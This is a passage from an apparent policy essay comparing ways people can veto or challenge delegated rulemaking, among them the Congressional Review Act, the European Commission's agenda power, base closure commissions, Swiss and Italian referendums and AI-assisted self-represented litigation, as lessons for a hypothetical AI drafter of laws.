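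Historical evidence gives the lawyer some support. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used a dataset of about 500,000 published cases going back to 1875 and found that, before *Loper Bright*, agencies' success in court had no consistent link to the prevailing doctrine. Doctrine may still matter, because agencies that expect deference may try bolder interpretations, which would keep their win rate level even though courts were upholding bolder interpretations than before.

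### Congress's veto

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 allows Congress to strike down a federal agency's rule by a resolution that both houses pass and the president signs. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the usual 60 votes. According to *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026), courts can't review the result, and the agency may not issue another rule "in substantially the same form".

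Presidents rarely want to cancel rules that their own officials have just written. The Act has therefore worked mainly when a new president and Congress cancel the last rules of an outgoing administration from the other party. Congress used it once before 2017, 16 times in the first Trump term, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025 than in every previous year combined* (2025) attributes 38 of these 42 disapprovals to Trump. Agencies issue more than 3,000 rules a year, and Congress has struck down about one in 2,000.

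The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains that only 13 of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 followed the usual pattern. One of its authors, Richard Revesz, ran President Biden's regulatory review office, so he was defending his own side's rules. Three other disapprovals cancelled waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards, although the GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that the waivers weren't rules. The remaining six applied to land management plans, which the agency had never sent to Congress because it didn't regard them as rules. When the GAO decided in 2025 that they were, the 60-day period for fast-track disapproval began, three years late for the oldest plan, which dated from 2022.

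In April 2026 both houses of Congress passed a resolution under the Congressional Review Act against a ban on mining in a Minnesota forest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expected the president to sign it (*The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). The official index in GovInfo's *Congressional Review Act* also lists 2026 resolutions against the plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument. If Congress can overturn any decision an agency failed to submit, even years later, people who hold oil leases or have made other plans under an old decision can't be sure it will last.

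The ban on reissuing a similar rule stops an agency from trying again, but it can also create false negatives. Five of the 13 ordinary disapprovals in 2025 removed rules that advocacy groups had sued to obtain. The groups won court-ordered deadlines, the agencies issued the rules late in Biden's term, and the new Congress cancelled them. The agencies may now be unable to issue anything similar. It is unclear how far the ban extends, though one appeals court has read it narrowly.

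The threat of disapproval also affected rules that Congress never acted on. The Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the period in which the next Congress could easily cancel them. This is a form of inhibitory control, but it seems to have changed only when the rules were finished, which is of little use to someone who objects to their content.

### The European Commission's monopoly

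The European Commission has more control over the legislative agenda than any American agency. Neither the elected Parliament nor the Council, where national ministers sit, can normally adopt legislation that the Commission hasn't proposed. They can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. In a few areas, such as police cooperation, a quarter of the member states can also propose a law.

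The Council can usually accept a proposal by a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the population. To amend it against the Commission's wishes, every member state must agree. Suppose the Commission proposes an emissions limit of 80, and 26 of the 27 governments would prefer 60. If the remaining government prefers 80, it can block the amendment, and the others must choose between 80 and no new law. With that one government's support, the Commission has the same power as the agenda-setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

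In practice the Commission accepts many compromises that Parliament and the Council negotiate, because either can reject the law altogether. The unanimity rule also doesn't apply in conciliation, a last stage of negotiation that few laws now reach. But the Commission's monopoly also covers repeal, so governments that come to regret a law can't remove it until the Commission proposes to, unless the law has an expiry date.

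The Commission may also withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted on it. In 2013 it withdrew one on financial assistance to countries outside the EU, because Parliament and the Council had agreed on changes it opposed. The Council sued, and in 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the withdrawal but ruled that the Commission has no general veto. The Commission must give reasons, and it can withdraw a proposal over amendments only if they would defeat the proposal's purpose.

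Under the "yellow card" procedure, national parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each country's parliament has two votes. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for proposals on criminal justice and policing, the Commission must review its proposal. It can still keep the text unchanged if it explains why.

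National parliaments first triggered the yellow card in 2012, against a proposal on the right to strike known as Monti II. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2007 that strikes could unlawfully restrict companies' freedom to operate across borders, and the Commission wanted to clarify how to balance the two. Parliaments holding 19 of the 54 votes objected, one more than necessary, and the Commission withdrew the proposal. The objections may not have caused the withdrawal. The Commission denied any breach of subsidiarity and said that the proposal lacked enough support in the European Parliament and the Council. Its legal basis also required unanimity in the Council, so a single government could have blocked it anyway.

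The next two cases suggest that the other obstacles mattered more than the card. Parliaments reached the threshold again in 2013, over a European public prosecutor, and in 2016, over the pay of workers whose employers send them abroad. The Commission kept both proposals, and both eventually became law, though the first applies in only some member states.

Citizens have had mixed results when asking the European Commission to propose laws through the European Citizens' Initiative. In 2014 the Commission declined to act on "One of Us", which had about 1.7 million signatures and called for an end to EU funding of activities that destroy human embryos. The courts upheld its refusal. In response to "End the Cage Age", the Commission promised legislation against caged farming by the end of 2023, but it missed that date. "Right2Water" did better, since the EU later adopted rules on access to drinking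 water that met some of its demands.

The Commission is nevertheless easier to discipline than these rules suggest, because Parliament can remove the people who choose what to propose, which the yellow card does not allow. Parliament elects the Commission's president, approves the commissioners as a group and can dismiss them all by a two-thirds vote. It has never dismissed them, but in 1999 the entire Commission resigned when dismissal looked likely.

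### Closing military bases

Congress set up the base closure commissions because it was bad at closing military bases itself. The Defense Department had more bases than it needed, but each one employed some member's voters, and members helped one another resist closures. Hardly any major bases closed in the decade before the first round in 1988.

In that round a commission drew up the list. Under a 1990 law, the Defense Secretary wrote the first version using published criteria that gave priority to military value. An independent commission then held hearings, visited bases and could change the list where the Secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president could accept the whole list or send it back once. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against all of them within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution.

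Nobody could remove individual bases from the final list, so a member who wanted to save one had to persuade colleagues to reject the whole list. In 2005 the House voted down a resolution to do so by 324 votes to 85, and Congress has never overturned a list.

The rounds closed 16 major bases in 1988, 26 in 1991, 28 in 1993, 27 in 1995 and 24 in 2005. By official estimates, the first four save about $7 billion a year. The cost of the 2005 round rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35 billion, and government auditors reduced its expected net saving over 20 years from about $36 billion to about $10 billion. That round moved many units between bases, which required expensive new buildings. Congress could not reject the costly moves and keep the closures that paid for themselves.

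Courts could not help much either. Opponents of closing the Philadelphia naval shipyard, including Senator Arlen Specter, sued over the 1991 closure list, and the Supreme Court held in 1994 that courts could not review their challenge.

Even so, people who lost a base had better reason to call it tough luck than most people who lose a political decision. The criteria were public, and the commissioners heard objections and accepted some of them. In 2005 the commission refused to close the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the naval shipyard at Portsmouth, both of which the Pentagon had wanted to close.

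Bundling the closures was deliberate, and it was defensible because most members agreed that some bases had to close, each closure hurt one area badly, and the savings were spread across the country. Few questions meet those conditions, so the same defence wouldn't apply to an AI drafter that put a year's policy on housing, policing and schools into one package.

### What would change with an AI drafter?

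In the two American systems, measures take effect unless somebody stops them, and very few are stopped. Citizens might veto measures more often than Congress does, since a popular veto wouldn't need a president's signature. But under any system that relies on people to object, most measures will probably go through, including some that deserved an objection.

The human experts are also easier to control than the model regime's operator, whom citizens cannot dismiss. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation to expert bodies works because those who delegate can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. The paper is about superintelligent AI, but its argument also applies to an ordinary drafter. Presidents can dismiss most agency heads, Parliament can dismiss the Commission, and each base closure commission ended when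 its work was done. Congress has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another round of closures.

Citizens can also find out which experts to blame. A base closure commission had at most a dozen members, who in the later rounds voted in public on individual bases. American agencies work under separate statutes with separate staffs, so one agency's habitual mistake doesn't automatically appear in another's rules. A single AI system that drafted for all of them could repeat the same mistake in aviation, housing and medicine.

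The largest difference may be speed. Courts ruled on about 17% of the major rules in Dimenstein and colleagues' data. If agencies had issued ten times as many and courts had still ruled on 320, the share would have been under 2%. Stiglitz argues that courts already have an incentive to defer to agencies in most cases because they lack the capacity to review each one afresh. A larger caseload would strengthen that incentive. Ascher notes that the Transportation Department's general counsel, who wanted AI to draft rules in minutes, also talked of "flooding the zone". A monthly cap on the number of measures the operator could publish would protect scrutiny but sacrifice some of the speed that made AI attractive.

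An AI drafter could easily improve on agencies by replying to every comment. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of comments to any agency response. But if Love is right about why agencies cite comments, commenters' lack of influence is a bigger problem than the lack of replies.

An operator who used a language model to simulate public comments instead of holding the consultation would miss much of the opposition, and the real objections would arrive only after the measure was in force. When Spangher and colleagues had models generate comments on real proposals, only 5% of the claims in those comments opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the claims people made.

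## What have optional referendums and popular vetoes done to policy?

Swiss citizens have been able to veto federal laws since 1874. Under the optional referendum, opponents of a new law have 100 days from its official publication to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, the law goes to a popular vote, and a majority of those voting decides. Any eight of the 26 cantons, the states of the Swiss federation, can also demand a vote. There is no minimum turnout, and the law normally does not take effect before the vote. Parliament can put an urgent law into force at once. If that law is meant to last more than a year and opponents force a vote, it lapses after a year unless voters have accepted it.

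Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a fact sheet by the parliament's own staff, gives the record for four recent terms:

| Parliamentary term | Acts open to an optional referendum | Put to a vote | Struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–11 | 241 | 7 (2.9%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| 2011–15 | 247 | 12 (4.9%) | 2 (0.8%) |
| 2015–19 | 204 | 12 (5.9%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| 2019–23 | 244 | 21 (8.6%) | 8 (3.3%) |

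The long-run shares are similar. Leuzinger, in *Threat of referendum 'sword' keeps politicians in check*, counts 2,459 Swiss acts that citizens could have challenged between 1874 and about 2017. Opponents forced a vote on 177 of them and won 78 times. By March 2024, there had been 210 votes and 87 rejections (Federal Statistical Office, 2024). Voters have therefore rejected about 3% of the acts open to challenge and about 40% of those that reached the ballot.

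Results vary a lot from year to year. In 2024 Swiss voters struck down four of the six laws they voted on, including a motorway expansion and two changes to tenancy law. In 2026 they upheld at least three. They approved separate taxation of spouses in March. In June 53% backed tighter rules on civilian service, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*, and in November 54.3% backed looser controls on arms exports, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026).

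Many signature drives fail. Bühlmann records that in 2014 opponents of an agreement to share tax data with the United States collected 35,264 signatures, too few to force a vote. Citizens also can't challenge the federal budget or the ordinances in which the government fills in the details of a law. Parliament has to put important rules into a statute, but it largely decides for itself which rules are important. An operator with the same discretion could keep awkward provisions away from voters by calling them details.

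### Bargaining before the vote

In *Plebiszit und pluralitäre Demokratie* (1970), the Swiss political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that the referendum matters mainly because it changes how laws are drafted. Lawmakers don't want to lose a bill after years of work, so they find out early which associations, parties and cantons could force a vote, and offer them enough concessions to keep them from trying. Officials send drafts out for consultation, groups say what they would fight, and the government revises the text before parliament sees it. Linder and Mueller (2021) write in *Consensus Democracy* that lawmakers can no longer make Swiss law without involving interest groups early in the drafting.

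The early history fits this account. The Swiss Parliament's *Erste Referenden* shows that voters rejected five of the first seven challenged laws, including two attempts to tax men who did no military service. Catholic conservatives, whom the governing Radicals had shut out of power, used the referendum against one law after another until the Radicals gave them a seat in the government in 1891. Voters rejected 26 of 40 challenged laws (65%) between 1874 and 1931, and have rejected about 36% since then. The rate may have fallen because drafters learned what would pass, but opponents may also have become more willing to challenge popular laws.

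Drafters can learn from a defeat, as they did with the Swiss law on electronic identity. In 2021, 64% of voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued digital identity documents. The government then proposed a version in which the state would issue them, and voters approved it in September 2025 with 50.4%. The veto changed the law in the way its opponents wanted, but delayed it by more than four years.

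Concessions don't always work. Before a 2017 vote on energy policy, Leuzinger explains, the left and centre offered business more money for energy-efficient renovation. This helped win over most of the centre-right Radicals, and the law passed. The same year, parliament tried to balance a higher retirement age for women with an extra 70 francs a month in pensions. The far left objected to the higher retirement age and the right to the extra pension money, and voters rejected the reform after seven years of work.

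Successful bargaining is hard to measure because no vote follows it. Barankay did not find more votes in cantons with lower hurdles to the ballot, so easier access does not seem simply to produce more challenges. Governments in those cantons may adapt their policies to the greater threat of a vote, as Neidhart would expect, or voters may be able to pay attention to only so many questions. In 2015, Pascal Sciarini and colleagues found that more of the bargaining took place in parliament, and less in the stages before it, than in the 1970s.

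Neidhart's account is more about organised groups than citizens. A farmers' union that can collect 50,000 signatures gets a hearing, while people without such an organisation may lose out from the compromise.

### Italy's quorum

Italians can vote to repeal all or part of a law already in force. Under Article 75 of the constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand a vote, except on taxes, budgets, amnesties and treaties. The Constitutional Court first decides whether the question is admissible. Repeal then requires a majority of the votes and a turnout of more than half the electorate.

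This quorum gives supporters of a law a reason to stay home. Suppose that of every 100 eligible voters, 45 want to repeal a law, 25 want to keep it and 30 never vote.

| What the law's supporters do | For repeal | Against repeal | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vote | 45 | 25 | 70% | The law falls |
| All stay at home | 45 | 0 | 45% | The law stands |
| Six vote | 45 | 6 | 51% | The law falls |

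In the last row, the law is repealed because six people turn out to defend it. A side that expects to lose an open vote does better by staying at home with the 30 people who aren't interested. That side then also has a reason to stop debating the law, since publicity raises turnout. And because most of the people who still vote want repeal, neighbours and employers can guess how they voted.

At first Italy's turnout quorum was no obstacle. In 1974, 88% of the electorate voted on divorce, and 59% of voters kept it legal. In 1991 the former prime minister Bettino Craxi suggested that people go to the beach instead of voting, but turnout was 62.5% and voters changed the electoral law. Since 1997, only the 2011 votes on nuclear power, water and ministers' legal privileges have met the quorum. In 1999 a proposal to change the electoral law won 91.5% of the valid votes but failed because turnout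 was 49.6%. More than 40% of the electorate had voted for it and 4% against.

Turnout in Italy's 2022 referendums on the justice system was 21%. In June 2025 it was about 31%, for four questions on workers' rights and one that would have halved the ten years most foreigners must live in Italy before they can apply for citizenship. Parties in the governing coalition had encouraged abstention. The proposals failed for lack of a quorum, though some might have lost without one. Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães compared national referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007 and estimated that turnout quorums increase abstention by more than ten percentage points. Most Swiss votes would miss Italy's quorum, since average turnout in Switzerland was 42.5% in 2023.

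Denmark has a better way to stop a small, determined minority from cancelling a law. A third of the members of parliament can call a referendum on a bill, but the bill falls only if a majority of voters, making up at least 30% of the electorate, vote against it. Under this rule, a vote for the bill can never help to defeat it, so supporters have no reason to abstain.

Italian voters have also made new law by deleting words from existing law. In 1993 they removed a few words that required a Senate candidate to win 65% of the vote in a district. This turned a largely proportional system into one where most seats went to the leading candidate in each district. The 2025 citizenship question used the same technique. If citizens in the model regime could veto parts of a measure, skilled campaigners could make some new policies this way, but only those that could be produced by deleting words from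 the drafter's text.

### Vetoes in American states

Citizens of 23 American states can force a vote on a law their legislature has passed. Since 1906 they have done so more than 500 times, and voters have struck down nearly two-thirds of those laws. This share is much higher than in Switzerland, possibly because campaigning across a large state is so expensive that opponents only challenge laws they expect to defeat.

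In most of these states, opponents can suspend a law by handing in enough signatures, so a petition is useful even to a side that will lose the vote. In 2014, California banned thin plastic shopping bags, starting in July 2015. Bag manufacturers paid for a petition that delayed the ban by 16 months, until November 2016, when 53% of voters upheld it.

Suspending a law also gives its opponents something to trade. In 2022 California set up a council that could raise fast-food workers' wages to $22 an hour. Restaurant companies gathered the signatures for a referendum, and the law was on hold when they reached a deal with the unions in 2023. Workers got a $20 minimum wage, the council got weaker powers, and the companies withdrew the referendum. This is Neidhart's bargain, except that two well-funded interests made it after the law had passed, and voters had no part in it.

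Legislatures can often avoid the veto by attaching an emergency clause, which in many US states puts a law into force at once and exempts it from referendum. Switzerland's rule is safer because an urgent law there either faces a vote later or expires. If an AI's operator could declare emergencies itself, with no deadline, it could largely avoid the popular veto.

### Which power did the researchers study?

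Erne (2002), in *Obligatorisches Referendum, Plebiszit und Volksbegehren*, separates votes that a constitution requires, votes that a government chooses to call and votes that citizens demand. Studies of "direct democracy" often combine several kinds, and many of the best-known ones are about initiatives, in which citizens write the text. The Swiss federal record shows how differently the instruments work:

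| Vote | Who writes the text? | What triggers the vote? | Result up to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory referendum | Parliament | The constitution, for example when parliament amends it | 176 accepted, 66 rejected |
| Optional referendum | Parliament | 50,000 signatures or eight cantons | 123 accepted, 87 rejected |
| Popular initiative | Citizens | 100,000 signatures | 26 accepted, 208 rejected |

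A compulsory referendum is similar to a popular veto because citizens can only accept or refuse a measure, but opponents don't have to organise to trigger the vote.

Combining referendums with initiatives can produce the inconsistency that Pettit feared. In March 2024 Swiss voters adopted an initiative for a thirteenth monthly pension payment each year. In November 2026, Le News reports, 55.2% voted against raising value-added tax from 8.1% to 8.5% to help pay for it. The payment will cost more than 4 billion francs a year at first, and the increase would have raised 1.4 billion. Voters may want the money to come from somewhere else, so the two votes don't strictly contradict each other, but parliament now has to find a source they will accept.

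### Spending

All Swiss cantons require or allow popular votes on large items of spending, according to the Centre for Democracy Studies Aarau's *National and cantonal referendums in comparison*, though the federal government has no such vote. Feld and Matsusaka, in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, compared cantons from 1980 to 1998, some of which required a vote on any new programme above a certain cost. They estimated that this requirement reduced spending by 19% in the median canton, after allowing for demographic and other influences.

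Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann found a smaller effect, about 12%, in a 2011 study of all the cantons from 1890 to 2000. Their study differs mainly in what it compares. Suppose people in one canton dislike public spending, so they elect frugal politicians and also insist on spending referendums. If a neighbouring canton has neither, anyone comparing the two will credit the referendums with savings that the politicians would have made anyway. Funk and Gathmann used their longer period to compare each canton with itself before and after its rules changed, which removes the effect of any constant difference in attitudes. In separate work, they used federal votes to show that people in cantons with more direct democracy are more conservative about public money.

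Attitudes can change too, and a canton may introduce a referendum just as its people turn against spending. It may also introduce one because it has been spending heavily, which would hide some of the referendum's effect. Funk and Gathmann tried to correct for this reverse influence, but no method is certain to remove it. The periods also differ, and a canton provided far fewer services in 1900 than in 1990. So the two estimates need not conflict, and both suggest that compulsory votes reduce spending.

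This is consistent with the evidence from Oregon school budgets. When voters in a canton reject a new concert hall, the canton keeps everything it already has, so officials can't threaten them with school closures.

An optional veto probably has less effect on spending than a compulsory vote, because many items would never attract a challenge. Initiatives can raise or lower spending. John Matsusaka found that American states with initiatives spent less than other states in the late twentieth century but more in the first half of the century. If voters' wishes changed between the two periods, initiatives may have moved spending closer to what voters wanted both times.

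### Closeness to majority opinion

Matsusaka's results suggest that researchers can easily miss direct democracy's effect on how closely policy matches opinion if they look only for an average change. Suppose voters in one state want more spending than their legislature provides, and voters in another want less. If the initiative works perfectly, spending will rise in the first state and fall in the second, and the two changes can cancel out in the average.

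In papers published in 2004 and 2011, the political scientist Simon Hug argued that a proper test of whether direct legislation makes policy more responsive must measure what voters want and how far policy is from it. He said earlier work had used statistical models that were unsuited to this, including a 1996 study by Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin that found no gain in responsiveness from initiatives. With a more suitable model, Hug found evidence that direct legislation does bring policy closer to voters' preferences.

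Later research has mostly found the same. Matsusaka (2010) compared policy with majority opinion on ten prominent issues, such as the death penalty, in the 50 American states. Policy matched the majority view only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A match was 18 to 19 percentage points more likely in states with the initiative. In 2016 Lucas Leemann and Fabio Wasserfallen found that direct democracy in the Swiss cantons brought policy closer to public opinion mainly where politicians and citizens disagreed.

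These results are much less informative about a popular veto, which can't supply a policy that the legislature never passed. A veto can keep policy close to majority opinion when the legislature tries to move away from it. In Ohio in 2011, for example, about 61% of voters rejected a law restricting public workers' right to bargain collectively. Few studies isolate this effect of the veto.

### Minorities

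Until 2003 some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual foreigners could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's origin, job, education and language skills. Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner used these leaflets to study about 2,400 applicants between 1970 and 2003. Country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe, and the gap was larger in municipalities more hostile to foreigners.

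This doesn't show whether politicians would have behaved any better. In July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled against such ballots, because an authority that refuses citizenship must give reasons, which a secret ballot can't provide. Many municipalities handed the decision to elected councils, at different times. Hainmueller and Hangartner followed some 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared the change in naturalisation rates in those that switched with the change in those that hadn't yet. Rates rose by about 60% after politicians took over, and the increase was largest for the groups that voters had treated worst.

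Hainmueller and Hangartner think politicians behaved differently from voters because politicians had to justify a refusal and an applicant could take them to court. Voters didn't have to explain themselves. The councillors came from the same towns and depended on the same voters, so they may have been no more tolerant than the voters were. This supports Pettit's preference for challenge by argument, at least where the decision singles out a person. But a popular veto on general laws doesn't single anyone out in the same way, so the 60% figure can't be applied to it directly.

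A compulsory referendum prolonged the exclusion of Swiss women from voting. Only men could vote on whether to end it, although women had the most at stake. In 1958 parliament approved a constitutional amendment to let women vote in federal elections, but two-thirds of the men who voted rejected it in 1959. Men did not accept the change until 1971. Since parliament had already approved the reform, the referendum requirement delayed it by 12 years. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men were still refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs in 1990, when the Federal Supreme Court overruled them.

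Optional referendums have also delayed equality, even after women could vote. The constitution had provided for maternity insurance since 1945, but voters rejected laws to create it in 1987 and 1999, and only accepted paid maternity leave in 2004. But voters upheld a law against racial discrimination in 1994, civil partnerships for same-sex couples in 2005 and same-sex marriage in 2021, after opponents challenged each of them.

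American voters have been less consistent. In 2009 Maine's voters repealed a law that allowed same-sex marriage, with 53% in favour of repeal. Three years later they legalised it by initiative, and voters in Maryland and Washington upheld similar laws in popular veto votes. If Maine's voters had only had a veto, they would have had to wait for the legislature to pass another law.

Voters can use a veto to remove a new protection for a minority, but not to impose a new restriction. The veto is therefore less dangerous to minorities that the law already treats well than to those still waiting for equal treatment. Switzerland's ban on building minarets, which 57.5% of voters approved in 2009, came from an initiative rather than a veto.

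### Are people better off?

Lower public spending benefits people only if taxpayers put the money to better use than the government would have. Kübler's review of research on Switzerland reports converging evidence that direct democracy has calmed political conflict, favoured economic growth and made citizens more satisfied. One study behind the growth claim, by Lars Feld and Marcel Savioz in 1997, found output per head about 5% higher in cantons where voters had more control over budgets. But richer cantons may differ in other ways, and neither this study nor the spending studies isolate the effect of the optional referendum.

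The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than Kübler's summary suggests. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) used a survey of more than 6,000 residents and scored each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6. For each extra point, the share of people who gave their life the highest rating was 2.8 percentage points higher. However, German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French-speaking ones, and people in the two regions may answer such questions differently. David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust relationship between direct democracy and satisfaction after accounting for language, religion and other differences.

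No study seems to have measured how the laws that Swiss voters rejected would have affected people's income, health or security. Researchers could compare families before and after paid maternity leave began in 2005, but no such comparison is possible for the motorway expansion that voters refused in 2024.

Frey and Stutzer also found that the benefit appeared smaller for foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but can't vote on them. If that difference is real, part of what citizens gain comes from having a say, whether or not the policies are any better.

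## Who is able to challenge, and does AI assistance narrow the gap?

In most Swiss cantons, foreign residents can't vote on the laws they live under. Many people who do have a right to challenge a measure never use it, often sensibly, because the burden of a challenge would outweigh what they could expect to gain.

Suppose one new rule costs each of 1,000 street traders £300, and another costs a supermarket chain £300,000. A challenge to either costs £2,000 in fees and lost working time and has an even chance of success. The chain brings a challenge because it can expect to gain £150,000, but a trader who can expect to gain only £150 does not. Together the traders have as much at stake as the chain, but somebody would have to organise them, and each would rather let the others pay because striking down the rule helps them all.

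If an AI system could prepare the challenge for £100, a trader could afford to act alone. But this would be worthwhile only if her chance of winning stayed above one in three, and so far the evidence that AI makes challenges cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it helps people win them.

### Repeat players

In a 1974 essay, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that experience also gives an advantage. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* summarises his distinction between one-shotters, who seldom deal with the legal system and tend to have few resources, and repeat players, who deal with it all the time. A repeat player can prepare for challenges in advance, reuse its research from one case to the next and, as *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) notes, build informal relations with judges and court clerks. It can also settle cases that might set a bad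 precedent and fight those it expects to win. A one-shotter, such as a tenant who gets a good offer on the day of the hearing, has little reason to refuse it for the sake of future tenants.

Australia's welfare department did much the same over Robodebt, by not appealing tribunal rulings against it and settling the class action before trial. In the model regime, the operator would have more experience of challenges than anyone else, since it would be a party to every one.

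Results in court fit Galanter's argument. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, governments have generally done better in litigation than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. But *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on the research Galanter inspired, objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself mattered. Governments also write much of the law they litigate under, and they can drop a weak case before a judge rules. Good advice may make up for inexperience but not for a statute that favours the other side.

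### Who uses the rights they have?

Few people appeal even when appeals usually succeed. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run publicly funded health cover, mostly for older Americans. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in 2023, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed, according to KFF, a health-policy organisation. The refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, nearly twice as many wrong refusals went unchallenged as were reversed on appeal.

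Complaining to an ombudsman is free, but older, educated men were over-represented among the ombudsman users Naomi Creutzfeldt surveyed in several European countries. Forcing a popular vote is far more expensive. In 2026 California required 546,651 signatures for a referendum on a law, which would cost about $5.5 million to collect at $10 each, before the campaign began. Bag manufacturers and restaurant companies could afford that, but most groups of tenants or patients couldn't.

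Money and organisation also matter when agencies ask for comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001, and compared what commenters asked for with how the final rules differed from the proposals. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as businesses supplied a larger share of the comments. These rules drew fewer than 60 comments each on average, so the result may not apply to famous controversies. Agencies may also have been responding to the quality of the evidence businesses sent rather than to who sent it, though good evidence costs money too.

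The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules more readily for coalitions that bring together different kinds of organisation, as she explains in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. An AI system can write a comment for a patients' group in minutes, but someone still has to persuade a hospital and a trade union to sign it.

In American debt cases, if the person being sued doesn't reply, the court can enter a default judgment for the creditor without a trial. David Engstrom of Stanford blames low participation on the time and money it takes, the lack of lawyers and a confusing process, according to Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted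 default judgments. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. The court was supposed to check these claims itself, but it missed errors that the absent defendants could not point out. Silence has a similar result in the model regime, where a measure takes effect if nobody objects.

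### More people in court, but few winners

For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of US federal civil cases, leaving out those from prisoners. They filed about 23,000 a year between 2005 and 2022, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. In the 2025 fiscal year they filed 41,490, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied what happened to these cases, using court records and 46 million docket entries, which log each motion, reply and order:

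| | Before ChatGPT | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases from people without lawyers | About 11% | 16.8% in 2025 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 in mid-2025 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 in mid-2025 |
| Self-represented cases that a judge dismissed | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
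| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The last four rows cover cases that ended within 180 days. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. But the timing and the types of case are consistent with that explanation. Filings rose in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is setting out the facts in a standard form, but hardly rose in patent or securities law.

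People without lawyers are about as likely to get a result as before, but many more of them are bringing cases. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so more people got something, although the records don't show how much.

Comparing complaints that seem to be AI-written with others filed in the same period gives a less encouraging result. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored civil rights and similar complaints on three signs of AI writing: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the rest. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 48% ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39%. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs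 won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the rest, but the flagged group had only about three wins, against 28 in the rest, which is too few to tell much about which group wins more often.

AI may have made these complaints worse, perhaps by adding authorities that didn't fit the facts. It may also have brought in people with weaker cases, whom a lawyer would have talked out of suing. Some complaints from before ChatGPT crossed Cohen-Sasson's threshold, so the flagged group includes some people who wrote their complaints without AI. Many recent cases are still open.

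Cohen-Sasson also found that in 79% of the flagged complaints the plaintiff's name had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others, which suggests that AI helps newcomers and not just habitual litigants. It is less clear that it helps the poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts give to people who can't afford the $405 filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared. Applied to the average number of filings per quarter, those shares imply that self-represented cases rose by about 30% among poorer people with a waiver and by about 70% among those without one.

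Vermont's federal court shows AI assistance at its most useful against a government agency. Self-represented filings there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking the court to make the immigration service decide a long-delayed application. The Decoder describes online guides that recommend drafting the petition with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it and filing in Vermont because the court is fast. The petitioners all have much the same complaint, so they can use the same template. The agency may also end such a case by deciding the application, which gives the petitioner what she wanted without the court recording a win.

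The table also shows that lawyers produce more documents. If both sides use AI, a one-shotter may have to answer more motions, with no colleague to help her.

### How much of it is AI?

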